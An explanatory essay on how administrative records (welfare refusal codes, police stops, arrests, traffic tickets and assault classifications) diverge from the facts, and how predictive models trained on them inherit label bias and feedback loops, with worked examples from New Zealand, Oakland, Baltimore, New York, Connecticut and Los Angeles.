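# Training AI on official records that do not match the facts

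## How an official record is made and what a model learns from it

Police forces, benefit offices, tax authorities, banks and hospitals keep administrative records of their work, such as whom an officer arrested, which application a clerk refused or which borrower stopped paying. Organisations have long used these records for accounts and statistics. Many now also use them to train predictive models, which are programs that find patterns in past cases and use them to score new ones. The developer picks a recorded outcome for the model to predict, called the label. For a benefit office, the label might be "committed fraud", and for a bank, "defaulted".

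A clerk's entry depends on the options in the form, the consequences of choosing each one, and whether anyone looked at the case, so it can differ from what happened. A model trained on these entries learns to predict entries, but the people who use it tend to read its output as a fact about a person.

New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development makes one-off Special Needs Grants to people who cannot pay for food. When staff refuse an application, they enter a coded reason. Staff gave "not an essential need" as the reason for refusing food more than 8,000 times in six years, and did so more often as time went on, according to 1News' *MSD told thousands food was 'not an essential need'* (2026), which drew on documents its reporters obtained under the Official Information Act. The ministry called this an administrative error. Graham Allpress, a general manager, said that some refusal categories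 apply only to certain payments and that staff had picked the wrong one. He added that the decision to refuse could still be correct.

Reporters have traced a few such refusals back to the conversation behind them. In April 2021 a woman in Lower Hutt asked for $20 for food after spending her money on a vet's bill. Newshub's *Ministry of Social Development clarifies food is 'essential'* (2021) reports that the operator turned her down because she had spent her last two grants on vet bills, but the letter she then received gave the reason as "Not an essential need". The ministry replied that someone had apparently picked the wrong item from a drop-down menu, which the system used to generate the letter. A manager said food should never be classified that way. The Spinoff's *Ministry apologises after beneficiary told food ‘not an essential need’* (2026) describes a similar case nearly five years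 later. Staff told a Christchurch student that she had used up her monthly allowance of $100, but her letter used the same phrase. The ministry apologised and said it was reminding staff to select the correct reasons. It seems that staff could still select "Not an essential need" for food requests.

So the ministry's account fits the cases that outsiders can check. It is harder to know whether it fits all 8,000. Allpress put the error at 0.094% of 8.5 million applications, but that understates how common it is among refusals, the only applications that get a refusal code. The ministry approves 94 to 96% of food applications each year, which leaves roughly 340,000 to 510,000 refusals. About one in fifty of those has a code that should never apply to food.

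A mistaken code for a refusal enters the statistics, while the true reason, if anyone wrote it down, stays in a note that nobody will count. In response to an information request, the Ministry of Social Development (2024) supplied a table of refusals by quarter and coded reason. It declined to count the applications that had triggered a budgeting obligation, because staff keep that information in notes on individual files and would have to read them one by one. The Ministry of Social Development (2026) also conceded that a person who gives up waiting at the Newtown service centre in Wellington and walks out may leave no record of having come for food.

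An institutional fiction is an entry that an institution treats as true, whether or not it matches what happened. The refusal code is an example, because the ministry sent letters and compiled tables based on it. Whether such a record is suitable for training depends on what the model is meant to predict. A developer could use these rows to predict whether the ministry will refuse an application, because the refusals did happen, but not to predict why, because the recorded reason is false.

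### Where institutional fictions come from

Some fictions are deliberate and harmless. After an adoption, American states issue a new birth certificate that names the adoptive parents. The law deems them the parents, and everyone involved knows what the document means. It would mislead only someone who used birth certificates to trace an inherited disease. Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, published the classic essays on legal fictions in 1930. His definition, which *Constitutional Fictions* quotes, covers a statement that its maker knows to be wholly or partly false, and also a false statement that people recognise as useful. He thought of fictions as scaffolding that lawyers should take down once it was no longer needed. *Legal fictions and the limits of legal language* (2013) stresses a less famous part of the essays, where Fuller treats legal fictions as one example of something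 that happens in many specialised languages. Administrative coding is one such language, but its fictions can be created by someone who doesn't know they are false. The clerk in New Zealand, for example, may have clicked on the wrong line.

Incentives also produce false records. *The Truth And Nothing But The Truth?* (2010) retells a much-repeated story about eighteenth-century England, where the theft of goods worth 40 shillings or more carried the death penalty. Judges regularly valued the goods below that line to spare defendants. Anyone who averaged the values in the court books would therefore underestimate the worth of what thieves stole.

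In other cases the form has no box for what happened. Garfinkel (2000), in *„Gute“ organisatorische Gründe für „schlechte“ Krankenakten*, the German edition of a chapter from 1967, describes a clinician who wants to help a research team but reaches a question that allows only "yes" or "no". He knows that either answer would distort this patient's case. He could write a note in the margin, but he knows of so many such cases that he would be annotating the whole form. He may therefore tick a box, and he then misreports the case because he is trying to follow the rules.

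Harold Garfinkel, a sociologist, had run into the problem when he tried to use clinic files. His team wanted to know how the psychiatric outpatient clinic at the University of California, Los Angeles, chose whom to treat, and worked through 661 cases. Coders could read the patient's sex straight off the file almost every time and the age in 91% of cases, but the occupation in only 39%. They could tell whether staff had planned or improvised the conference that decided on admission in under 10%. Effort explained some of this, since staff could judge a patient's age at a glance but needed an interview to get a work history. More money would not have solved the problem, however, because frank notes can put a career at risk and staff could not foresee who would one day read them.

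Garfinkel concluded that staff kept the folders knowing that someone might later ask whether the clinic had treated a patient properly. He contrasted two ways of reading them. An actuarial reading treats a record like a ledger of instalment payments, which means the same to every reader who knows the notation. A contractual reading requires someone who already knows how the clinic operates and can work out from scattered remarks what must have happened. Only a small part of the folders made sense when read actuarially, but training a model on files amounts to reading everything in them that way.

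Enforcement agencies' records also depart from the facts, because officers can record only what they come across. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues point out in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies* (2025) that police work tends to concentrate on poorer neighbourhoods, and so do the resulting crime data. In *A Note on the Uses of Official Statistics* (1963), the sociologists Kitsuse and Cicourel argued more generally that official rates have to be explained by what the organisations that compile them do. Officials leave out some offenders they know to be guilty, and relabel the offences of others as part of a deal. On this view, an arrest rate is a sound measure as long as it is taken to measure arrests rather than crime.

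Finally, an institution can treat missing information as an answer. Since March 2026, New Zealand's ministry has had to check at least once every 52 weeks whether people on certain payments still qualify. Staff could not keep up with the paperwork, and the ministry has confirmed that it wrongly suspended some people's payments as a result, according to NEWS WIRE's *Ministers told Parliament no benefits were cut but the ministry says some* (2026). The backlog had the same effect on those people as a finding that they no longer qualified.

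### What training does with a record

Let Y be the truth about a person, 1 if she committed the offence or has the illness and 0 if not. Let E be 1 if someone examined her case and 0 if not, and let R be the entry, 1 for a positive finding and 0 otherwise. The model receives x, a description of her with details such as age, address and earlier entries.

Training adjusts the model until its scores lie as close as possible to the labels. Suppose that a fraction p of the people who share the description x have a positive entry. If the model gives them all the score s, its average squared error is

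p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = (s − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on s, so the error is smallest when s equals p. The logarithmic loss, which developers use more often for yes-or-no labels, is also smallest there. A well-fitted model therefore estimates P(R=1 | x), the probability of a positive entry for people of that description, and the calculation does not involve Y.

To see how the two are related, assume for now that nobody gets a positive entry without an examination. Then

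P(R=1 | x) = e(x) · [ t(x) · (1 − m(x)) + (1 − t(x)) · f(x) ].

Here e(x) is the chance that someone examines a person of description x, and t(x) is the share of true cases among the people examined. The chance that an examiner misses a true case is m(x), and the chance that an examiner reports a case that does not exist is f(x). If the agency also enters findings about people nobody examined, there is a further term, (1 − e(x)) times the rate at which it does so.

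In the formula, R is a proxy for Y, a recorded quantity that stands in for the one people mean, as arrest stands in for offending. Fairness researchers, including Ceccon and colleagues, also use "proxy" for an input, such as a first name, that reveals a person's sex. Machine-learning papers often call the label the "ground truth", but that term is better kept for Y, the fact the label is meant to represent, as established independently of the record under test. Label bias is error in R that differs systematically between groups or kinds of case, and it can enter through e, m or f. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) similarly models the observed label as a noisy and biased version of an unobserved fair label. In its loan example, a rule turns some deserved approvals for one group into refusals, and there are also random mistakes.

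The simplest example comes from medicine. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) assumes that tests are accurate, so m and f are zero, and defines the label as the truth multiplied by 1 if the patient was tested and 0 if not, so every untested patient counts as healthy. Many models for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, take their labels from laboratory results. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) notes that these models treat untested patients as negative by definition. If doctors test one group less than another that is equally ill, the model will tend to underestimate that group's risk.

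A model trained only on the examined cases learns t(x), the rate among the people examined, and examiners do not choose at random. Dropping the unexamined cases still works if the choice to examine depended only on things in x. Researchers speak of selective labels when outcomes are known only for the cases that someone chose to examine, stop or approve. A bank, for example, never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the idea in machine learning to work from 2017, and in medicine, under the name "verification bias", to 1983. The paper studies a model that predicts acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, from an electrocardiogram. The decision to test also rests on clinical information outside the electrocardiogram, so tested and untested patients with the same electrocardiogram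 can differ in their risk, and the model cannot detect the difference.

### Two districts

Suppose two districts, North and South, each have 10,000 residents, and 10% of the residents in each use illegal drugs. Police search a random 5% of residents in North and 1% in South, and every search of a user turns up drugs. Police therefore record 50 offenders from 500 searches in North and 10 offenders from 100 searches in South. A model that knows only where people live will learn a risk of 0.5% for North and 0.1% for South, a fivefold difference, even though both districts have the same rate of drug use.

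Mistakes during the searches barely affect this result. Suppose officers miss half the users they search and wrongly report drugs on 2% of the non-users they search. North then has about 34 entries and South about 7. The ratio is still five because the error rates are the same in both places and cancel out, leaving the effect of the unequal searching.

A larger sample does little to correct a biased record, and it makes the wrong estimate look more certain. With 60 entries in all, a statistician would put the ratio between the districts somewhere from 2.5 to 10. With a million residents in each district and the same policing, the range narrows to between 4.7 and 5.4, although the true ratio is one. In related experiments on seven standard datasets, Ceccon and colleagues removed some or all members of a disadvantaged group from the training data, and separately changed some of that group's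 favourable labels to unfavourable ones. Label bias was the more serious problem, especially where other inputs revealed who belonged to the group.

The usual test will not catch the error either. Developers hold back part of the data and compare the model's predictions with the held-back labels, but those labels are also police entries. One common score is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. The district model scores 0.67 against the police entries, a modest success, but 0.5 against actual drug use, which is no better than chance. A model that gave everyone the correct risk of 10% would do badly on the held-out file, because it would predict 2,000 offenders where the file lists 60.

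Ceccon and colleagues could measure the harm because they had added the bias themselves and left it out of their test sets. Those sets may still contain wrong labels from the original data. One of the seven datasets, the Compas data on reoffending, takes its labels from criminal-justice records.

The deeper trouble is that the entries fit quite different worlds equally well. When searches are accurate, the formula shrinks to e(x) · t(x), and the file fixes only that product:

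| Possible world | North: searched | North: users | South: searched | South: users | Entries, North and South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal drug use, unequal policing | 5% | 10% | 1% | 10% | 50 and 10 |
| Equal policing, unequal drug use | 5% | 10% | 5% | 2% | 50 and 10 |
| More drug use in South | 10% | 5% | 0.5% | 20% | 50 and 10 |

In the last row, the district with a fifth of the entries has four times as many users. The entries are the same in every row, so no algorithm can tell the rows apart using the entries alone. An analyst who picks one row is assuming something about policing, even if she doesn't say so. If the police chief assumes equal policing and sends more patrols to North, next year's file will contain even more entries from North, which starts a feedback loop.

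A count of the searches would help, since 50 finds in 500 searches and 10 in 100 are both a rate of 10%. But it helps only if officers search at random, which they seldom do. If officers in South stop only people they have just seen buying something on a corner, they will find something in nearly every search, and South will look like the worse district.

Evidence can separate the worlds if officers' suspicion played no part in producing it. The cleanest form is a random audit, which examines cases drawn by lot. An audit of 500 residents in each district should find about 50 drug users in both if the first row is true, and about 50 in one and 10 in the other if the second is. Developers can also look for a label that follows the truth more closely, but they need an independent check on that label too. Audits of drug use are rarely possible because police in most democracies may not search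 people at random, so the independent evidence comes mainly from surveys in which people report their own drug use.

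## Drug arrests and predictive policing

Place-based crime forecasts rank the areas of a city by how much crime to expect in each, and police departments use them to decide where to send patrols. PredPol, one of the best-known systems, uses a method that George Mohler, Jeffrey Brantingham and colleagues published in 2015. They borrowed it from the study of earthquakes, where one shock makes others nearby more likely for a while. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give the forecast for an area at time t as

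λ(t) = μ + Σ θω · e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)).

Here μ is the area's background rate of crime. The sum runs over all earlier incidents in the area's records, and tᵢ is the time of each one. Each incident immediately raises the forecast by θω, and the increase then fades at a speed that depends on ω. If θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day, a burglary adds 0.02 crimes a day to the forecast at first and about half that a week later. The software estimates μ, θ and ω from past records.

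The method's only input is a list of when and where incidents happened, with nothing about race, income or anyone's previous arrests. But an incident gets onto the list only if a resident reports it or an officer discovers it, so the method forecasts recorded incidents rather than crimes. Burglaries are usually recorded because the victim calls the police. Nobody involved in a drug sale is likely to call, so records of drug incidents come mostly from officers and depend on where those officers were.

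### Oakland

In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested the PredPol method on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. They compared the records with an estimate of where people in the city used drugs. To make the estimate, they simulated a population of likely drug users from public health data, including a national survey that asks people about their own drug use.

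Ensign and colleagues, who reused the data, give figures for three parts of Oakland. The area with the most recorded incidents had 609, the area with the second most had 379, and an area they picked at random had 7. Estimated drug use varied much less, at 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36 incidents a day respectively. The first area therefore had 87 times as many recorded incidents as the random one, but only about 1.6 times as much estimated drug use.

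Lum and Isaac then simulated what would happen if Oakland's police followed the forecasts and added the crimes they discovered to the records. The forecasts moved further from the estimated drug use, and the simulated officers kept returning to the same neighbourhoods.

The estimate of drug use in Oakland applies survey answers from elsewhere to the city's residents, and some people lie about their drug use. Police are also more likely to notice dealing on a street corner than drug use at home, so part of the gap could reflect a real difference in public dealing. That difference would have to be very large to explain most of the gap, since the records exaggerate the contrast in estimated use more than fiftyfold.

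### Why the patrols keep going back

Ensign and colleagues explain the loop with an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two districts, and each ball stands for an earlier entry from one of them. Every morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and patrols its district. She adds another ball of the same colour only if she discovers a crime there. The researchers generously assume that she discovers crime at a district's true rate whenever she is in it.

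Suppose the urn starts with the 50 entries from North and 10 from South in the earlier example, and a day's patrol has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in either district. The officer starts with a five-in-six chance of going to North. Over the next 600 days she will, on average, spend 500 days in North and find 50 crimes, and 100 days in South and find 10. The urn will then hold 100 entries from North and 20 from South. All the new entries are accurate, but North still gets five-sixths of the patrols.

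In any single run, the split moves around by chance before it settles. In this urn model, the final split follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls. If North starts with 50 balls and the other district with 10, North's share will almost certainly end up between 70% and 95%. If each district starts with one ball, every final split is equally likely. The outcome depends on the old entries and on early luck, and the officer never learns that the two districts are alike.

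Ensign and colleagues prove that when the true crime rates differ, even if they are 10% and 11%, the district with more crime eventually gets all the patrols. Suppose a chief splits patrols evenly in the first year and afterwards divides them according to the previous year's discoveries. The district with the 11% rate produces 52.4% of the first year's discoveries, so it gets 52.4% of the patrols in the second year. It then produces 54.8% of the discoveries, because it has both more crime and more patrols. The ratio of its patrols to the other district's grows by a tenth every year. After ten years it has 72% of the patrols, and after fifty it has 99%.

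The urn moves far more slowly than this, because old entries never drop out of it. If the districts started even and had rates of 10% and 11%, the file would have to grow tens of billions of times over before one district got ten times as many patrols as the other. So the proof matters in practice only if the rates are further apart or the system discards old data. Both were true of the main Oakland simulations by Ensign and colleagues, in which each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day. When the urn used only discovered crimes, it eventually sent every patrol to the busiest area. Based on the drug-use estimates, that area should have received 56.7% of patrols when paired with the runner-up and 61% when paired with the random area. Ensign and colleagues report similar results for urns that keep every ball.

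Their correction is to throw away some of the discovered incidents, and more of them from the district that gets more patrols. The chance of keeping a discovery equals the share of patrols that go to the other district. On the first day of the example with equal crime rates, the chances are:

| Step | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| The officer goes there | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| She discovers a crime once there | 1/10 | 1/10 |
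| A new entry, without the correction | 1/12 | 1/60 |
| She keeps the discovery | 1/6 | 5/6 |
| A new entry, with the correction | 1/72 | 1/72 |

New entries now arrive at the same rate from both districts, as they should, but the old ones still count, so the patrol split changes slowly. After 600 days the file would hold about 60 entries from North and 20 from South, and North's share of the patrols would have dropped from 83% to 75%, still falling toward 50%. The officer would also have discarded about 40 of her 60 discoveries. She could instead keep all of them and give less weight to those from the district with more patrols, as survey statisticians do when some people were more likely than others to enter the sample.

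In simulations, the correction brought the urn close to the right split. Ensign and colleagues also improved PredPol's forecasts by filtering the incidents fed into it, without changing the software. Across 300 simulated one-year runs, the uncorrected forecasts varied widely and did not settle on the correct ratio, while the corrected ones fluctuated around it.

But the correction adjusts only for how often officers visit a district. If they search more people per hour in North, or overlook offenses in South that they would write up in North, the error remains. The correction also does not remove entries that officers invented.

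### Forecasting from victims' reports

The developers' main reply is that a police department can leave out drug arrests and forecast burglary or car theft from victims' reports, which don't require a patrol to be nearby. Some evidence suggests that arrests are a worse guide to crime than victims' reports. *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (Ziosi and Pruss, 2024) describes a study of Chicago in which arrests rose along with crime in wealthier areas. In poorer areas, arrests fell without a matching fall in crime. The researchers attributed the fall in arrests to stretched police resources and a preference for wealthier neighbourhoods.

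The urn model partly supports the developers. Ensign and colleagues also analysed an urn that gives equal weight to reported incidents and those police discover, assuming that reports match the true crime rate. By their formula, the busiest Oakland area would get about 66% of patrols when paired with the randomly chosen one, which is above the correct 61% but much closer to it than 100%.

Brantingham and colleagues (2018) also tested for bias in a field trial in Los Angeles. On some days human analysts chose 20 hotspots for patrols, and on others the algorithm did. They found no significant racial differences in arrests between the two kinds of day. This is good evidence that, in the short run, the algorithm did not make arrests more unequal than the analysts did. It doesn't show that either was fair, since both could have sent officers to the wrong places. In *A Comparative Simulation Study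 of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) add that the trial did not test where patrols would gather after long use of the algorithm.

Victims' reports are also incomplete, because people in some districts report a smaller share of the crimes they suffer. Semsar and colleagues summarise a study in which Nil-Jana Akpinar and colleagues simulated this problem in Bogotá. Akpinar's team generated artificial crimes, removed some to match each district's rate of victimisation, and then removed more to match how often its victims go to the police. They trained two forecasting methods on the remaining crimes, one of the same type as PredPol and one that used a simple moving average. Both predicted too few hotspots in districts where victims seldom reported crimes, whatever the actual crime rate.

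The simulation left out patrols, so a feedback loop played no part in the result. The error it shows could also run in the opposite direction from the one in Oakland, where neighbourhoods with a lot of past enforcement attracted still more. If residents distrust the police and report fewer crimes, their neighbourhood may get too little protection. A department that switches from drug arrests to burglary reports makes its data depend on residents' decisions to report crime instead of officers' decisions about arrests, and it would need a survey of crime victims to find out how much reporting differs between districts.

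### Baltimore

A biased forecast could still be better than the method a department would otherwise use. The usual alternative is hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with a lot of recent crime. Semsar and colleagues used police data to compare the two in a simulation of Baltimore covering 300 days from January 2019. They compared PredPol with two simple density maps, one based on a month of past crime and the other on at least a year. They ran each method in eight settings, which varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the crimes covered (all crimes or only aggravated assaults), and whether residents' reports were included.

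PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. In six, it also had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in officers relative to crime. But inequality between individual neighbourhoods grew over time in all eight settings under PredPol, in six under the one-month map, and in three under the longer map. By the last day, the longer map was the most accurate in six settings.

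The direction of the racial drift depended on the data. Lum and Isaac had found that patrols in Oakland concentrated in minority and low-income neighbourhoods. In Baltimore, PredPol drifted towards Black neighbourhoods when it used data on aggravated assaults, but in most settings it drifted towards White ones when it used data on all crimes.

These results assume that the police database contains every crime that happened, which Semsar and colleagues themselves say is untrue. The simulation therefore omits any drug sale that no officer saw. It counts a neighbourhood as over-policed if its share of officers exceeds its share of recorded crime. If Baltimore's police had recorded too little crime in White neighbourhoods, patrols there would look excessive when they weren't. The simulation also gives every crime the same 40% chance of being reported, which rules out the problem in the Bogotá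 study. So it can show how quickly each method concentrates patrols, but not which method comes closest to the real distribution of crime.

### People the police did not stop

Oakland's drug records exaggerated a difference between places, but records of police stops can hide a difference in how officers treat people, because the records omit everyone officers saw but did not stop. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) prove this in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* for studies of whether officers use more force against minority civilians. These studies usually compare how often officers use force in stops of minority and white people.

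Suppose officers have 100 encounters with minority civilians and 100 with white civilians, in identical circumstances. They see something serious in 20 encounters with each group and stop the person regardless of race. They see something minor in another 20 with each group and stop only the minority civilians. They stop nobody in the remaining 60 with each group. They use force in half of the serious stops and a tenth of the minor ones.

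| | Minority civilians | White civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 100 | 100 |
| Serious stops (with force) | 20 (10) | 20 (10) |
| Minor stops (with force) | 20 (2) | 0 (0) |
| Force per recorded stop | 30% | 50% |
| Force per encounter | 12% | 10% |

In the stop records, officers appear to use more force against white people, although minorities actually experience more. A model trained on these records to predict force would give white people higher scores.

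The proof follows the same reasoning. Let m be the rate of force in minority stops and w the rate in white stops. Let ρ be the share of minority stops that would not have happened if the person had been white. In those stops a white person would have faced no force at all, and in the others a white person would have faced force at the rate w. Had the minority civilians been white, the overall rate would therefore have been (1 − ρ)w, and the effect of race on them is

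m − (1 − ρ)w = (m − w) + ρw.

The usual comparison gives only m − w, so it is too low by ρw. In the example, half of the minority stops would not have happened if the person had been white, so the true effect is −20 + 25, or 5 percentage points. Controlling for variables such as the time or the precinct doesn't solve the problem, because it doesn't add the missing encounters to the data.

The argument assumes that officers record every use of force and never stop a white person they would not have stopped if that person were a minority. It also assumes that officers meet the two groups in comparable circumstances, apart from differences the researcher can adjust for.

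For all stops, including those of white people, Knox and colleagues can give only a range. To give an exact figure, they would need to know how often officers would have used force on the white people they stopped if those people had been minorities. White people get stopped only in serious cases, but the records of minority stops mix serious and minor cases. The lower bound assumes that force was equally common in both kinds of case, and the upper bound assumes that as much of it as possible occurred in the serious ones. In the example, the range is about −3 to +7 percentage points, and the true figure is about +3.

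The result therefore depends on ρ, and almost any value fits the stop records equally well. Knox and colleagues used a value of 0.32 for Black civilians, taken from a 2007 study of New York by Andrew Gelman and colleagues that compared stops with the previous year's arrests. Knox and colleagues consider this value conservative because arrests may also reflect discrimination. A second study found that stops of white people turned up evidence of the suspected crime more often than similar stops of Black people, which implies a value of at least 0.34.

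They applied the method to about five million stops by New York police between 2003 and 2013, which the economist Roland Fryer had already analysed. The usual comparison implied that police pushed Hispanic people against a wall 2.4 more times per 1,000 encounters because of their ethnicity. The corrected estimate was at least 22, or nine times as many. The article mistakenly printed 26, which the *Erratum* (2020) fixed. In *Corrigendum*, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2026) reported that they had also calculated a table of results for Black civilians with ρ at 0.35 instead of 0.32. The recalculated figures differ slightly but do not change the conclusions. Overall, the article estimated that 39% of the force police used against Black and Hispanic people would not have occurred had they been white, compared with 10% by the usual method.

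### Replies to the proof

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, object that some studies of discrimination can still work with selective records. Their example is a prosecutor who decides whether to charge people police have arrested. The arrests may be discriminatory, but a researcher can still ask whether the prosecutor would have treated the same file differently if it had described a person of another race. Comparing similar files can answer this if the researcher sees everything relevant that the prosecutor saw. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, repeated in response that selection can lead to drastic underestimates of discrimination.

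The objection is much stronger for charging decisions than for force during stops, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Prosecutors work largely from documents, which a researcher can sometimes obtain in full. Officers react to gestures or feelings of threat that they may never write down, and those same impressions can lead to both the stop and the force.

Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, accept that the records mislead but question the emphasis on people whom police stopped. They show that the effect of race within that group can have the opposite sign from its effect across all encounters. They prefer to multiply the ratio of force rates in the records by a correction factor. This factor is the ratio of minority to white people among stops, divided by the same ratio among encounters. In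 the example above, the ratio in the records is 30/50, or 0.6. Minorities make up two-thirds of stops but half of encounters, so the factor is 2. The corrected ratio is 1.2, which matches the force rates of 12% for minorities and 10% for white people across all encounters.

For New York, this raised the ratio of force against Black people to force against white people from 1.29 to between 13.6 and 32.3, depending on which survey was used to estimate encounters. These figures are rough because one survey covered residents of a metropolitan area larger than the city, and the other covered contacts with police across the whole country. Residents are also a poor proxy for the people officers meet. The Central Park precinct, for example, has 25 residents.

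The most recent challenge concerns the assumption about comparable circumstances. In *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions*, Leavitt, Bowers and Miratrix (2026) reanalysed the New York stops, allowing for both discrimination in stops and differences in whom officers meet. When they assumed plausible levels of discrimination in stops, they too found a substantial racial disparity in force. But officers who are quick to use force might also choose to patrol blocks with more minority residents, which would produce a disparity even if no officer treated two people differently because of race. Fairly small differences of this kind would undermine the conclusion that officers discriminate in using force. Census data show that most patrol areas are mixed enough for such differences to be possible, but whether they exist is unknown.

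Cameras might record the missing encounters, which better statistics can't supply. Knox and colleagues propose a study of traffic stops that uses highway cameras to record passing cars, whether or not police pull them over. Researchers could match number plates to police files to see which drivers officers stopped, searched or ticketed, and which they let go. Under the same assumptions, the only numbers they would need beyond those in the police files are how many minority drivers and how many white drivers went past.

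## Police records that were invented, downgraded or never checked

Some police records are wrong about the event itself. An officer may enter a traffic stop that never happened, file a stabbing as a minor assault, or list someone as a gang member on weak evidence. An auditor has to compare the entry with another record of the same event, such as a court's copy of a ticket or the officer's written account, to catch these errors.

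### Traffic stops in Connecticut

Connecticut law requires police to report the race and ethnicity of the drivers they stop, so that researchers can look for racial profiling. When a trooper writes a ticket, the courts also get a record, and the two records should match. The Connecticut Racial Profiling Prohibition Project, which monitors the stops, compared them after journalists revealed that four troopers had made up hundreds of tickets. The troopers did it to get better assignments, pay increases, promotions and specialty vehicles, according to CT Mirror. Officials said no driver ever received a fake ticket, which meant no driver could complain about one.

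The project's audit, released in June 2023, covered more than 800,000 infractions that 1,301 troopers reported between 2014 and 2021. The auditors could not corroborate 25,966 of them, about 3%, and thought the number of false records might exceed 58,000. They also found real tickets that were missing from the profiling data. The uncorroborated records were more likely to list white drivers and the missing tickets were more likely to involve Black or Hispanic drivers, so both errors lower the recorded share of minority drivers.

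Suppose troopers ticket 1,000 drivers, 300 of them Black or Hispanic. They fail to report 40 of those tickets, including 20 for minority drivers, and report 60 invented ones, including 6 for minority drivers. The file then has 1,020 tickets, 286 of them for minority drivers, so the minority share falls from 30% to 28%. This error is small for most purposes, but it could hide much of a modest racial disparity. A model trained on the file to predict who gets a ticket would learn the lower share.

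The governor appointed Deirdre Daly, a former federal prosecutor, to find out how much of this was deliberate. In February 2024, her team reported that 74 of the 81 serving officers the audit had flagged were unlikely to have done anything wrong on purpose, and it referred the other seven to internal affairs. CT Examiner's *Report Largely Clears State Police of Falsifying Traffic Stop Data* (2024) quotes the team's conclusion that nobody had meant to skew the racial data or hide their own profiling. The team mostly blamed carelessness, poor training and faulty equipment. One former trooper, now the police union's general counsel, had 224 tickets missing from the profiling data. He said his old car had no electronic ticketing, so he wrote tickets by hand and relied on dispatchers to enter the details.

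This is decent evidence that most of the discrepancies were mistakes, though Daly's team relied on the state police's own reconciliation of the records and did not examine whether officers had deliberately left stops out. In August 2024 state officials said that federal prosecutors had dropped their criminal investigation, according to Governing's *Feds Close Investigation into Connecticut’s Fake Traffic Tickets*. The prosecutors would not comment.

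A developer cleaning the data would need to know what is wrong with each entry, not only whether the officers were honest. If a trooper stopped a real driver and someone mistyped the ticket number, the entry may still be right about the driver, the place and the time, and deleting it would lose good data. If the trooper invented the stop, the whole entry should go. A failed match with the court file does not distinguish between the two cases. Connecticut DESPP's *Commissioner Higgins Provides Update on Investigation Into Racial Profiling Data* (2024) lists changes that should make matching easier, including compulsory electronic tickets and a ticket number for every infraction, but stops that end in a warning would still have no court record to match.

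### Serious assaults in Los Angeles

In February 2013 Nathan Hunter beat and choked his wife, stabbed her in the face with a screwdriver and threw her down a flight of stairs. He was sentenced to six years in prison, but the Los Angeles police database listed the attack as a simple assault, which does not count towards the city's total of serious crimes. According to the Los Angeles Times's *LAPD Misclassified Nearly 1,200 Crimes* (2014), the arresting officer described the attack as "spousal abuse", a supervisor approved the report without clarifying whether the assault was simple or aggravated, and a clerk entered the code for simple assault.

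Under FBI rules, an assault is aggravated if the attacker uses or threatens to use a dangerous weapon, causes a serious injury, or intends to cause one. Los Angeles Times reporters searched a year of crime summaries for words such as "stab" and found almost 1,100 aggravated assaults that Los Angeles police had recorded as minor offences. Counting them would have raised the official total by nearly 14%. The police reviewed 200 of the suspect cases at the reporters' request and conceded that 89% were wrong. The newspaper's second analysis, *LAPD underreported serious assaults, skewing crime stats for 8 years* (2015), put the number of misrecorded assaults at 14,000 between 2005 and 2012. It used a machine-learning classifier trained on the cases from the first investigation.

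The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Crime Classification Practices* (2015) found a bigger problem by reading 3,856 full reports. Most came from categories where errors were likely, and the review weighted the results to represent all reports on file. It estimated that between 2008 and 2014 police put about 3,700 aggravated assaults a year, roughly a quarter of the total, in the wrong category. By that estimate, the true total was about 36% higher than the recorded one, or 30% higher after allowing for minor assaults that police had recorded as serious.

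Many officers blamed the department's targets. Each of its 21 divisions had a monthly target for serious crimes, and officers believed that repeatedly missing it would hurt their chances of promotion. In one division, an internal investigation found that a detective had downgraded nearly 100 serious assaults in seven months. Two clerks said he had told them to record all domestic violence as minor. His captain concluded that he had tried to "cook the books", but the police chief decided that he had not acted deliberately.

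Eli Silverman, a criminologist, told the newspaper that honest mistakes should go in both directions about equally often, but nearly all of these turned serious crimes into minor ones. That pattern suggests deliberate downgrading, though coding rules can also produce one-sided errors. The inspector general found that the database had no code for "felony battery", an assault without a weapon that causes serious injury, so clerks tended to enter "battery", which the computer counted as a simple assault. Between 2008 and 2013, officers did not specify the type of assault in more than three-quarters of domestic violence and child abuse reports, and clerks often entered "simple" by default. The department also did not generally count brandishing a weapon as aggravated assault, although the FBI's rules did. Such cases made up 27% of the errors.

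So most of the undercount probably did not require anyone to cheat, but targets may help explain why it lasted. An internal audit in 2009 had already found that one in ten simple assaults in its sample should have been classified as aggravated, and a department that wants lower crime figures has little reason to rush to correct an error that lowers them.

The effect on a model depends on how the errors are distributed. If every division downgraded the same share of assaults, a forecast would underestimate violence everywhere but still rank the divisions correctly. But if two divisions each have 100 serious assaults, and one downgrades 10 and the other 40, the records will show 90 and 60. A chief who assigns patrols in proportion to those counts will send 60% of them to the first division. A model that predicts serious assault for individuals would also underestimate the danger of domestic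 violence, because clerks so often recorded it as simple assault by default.

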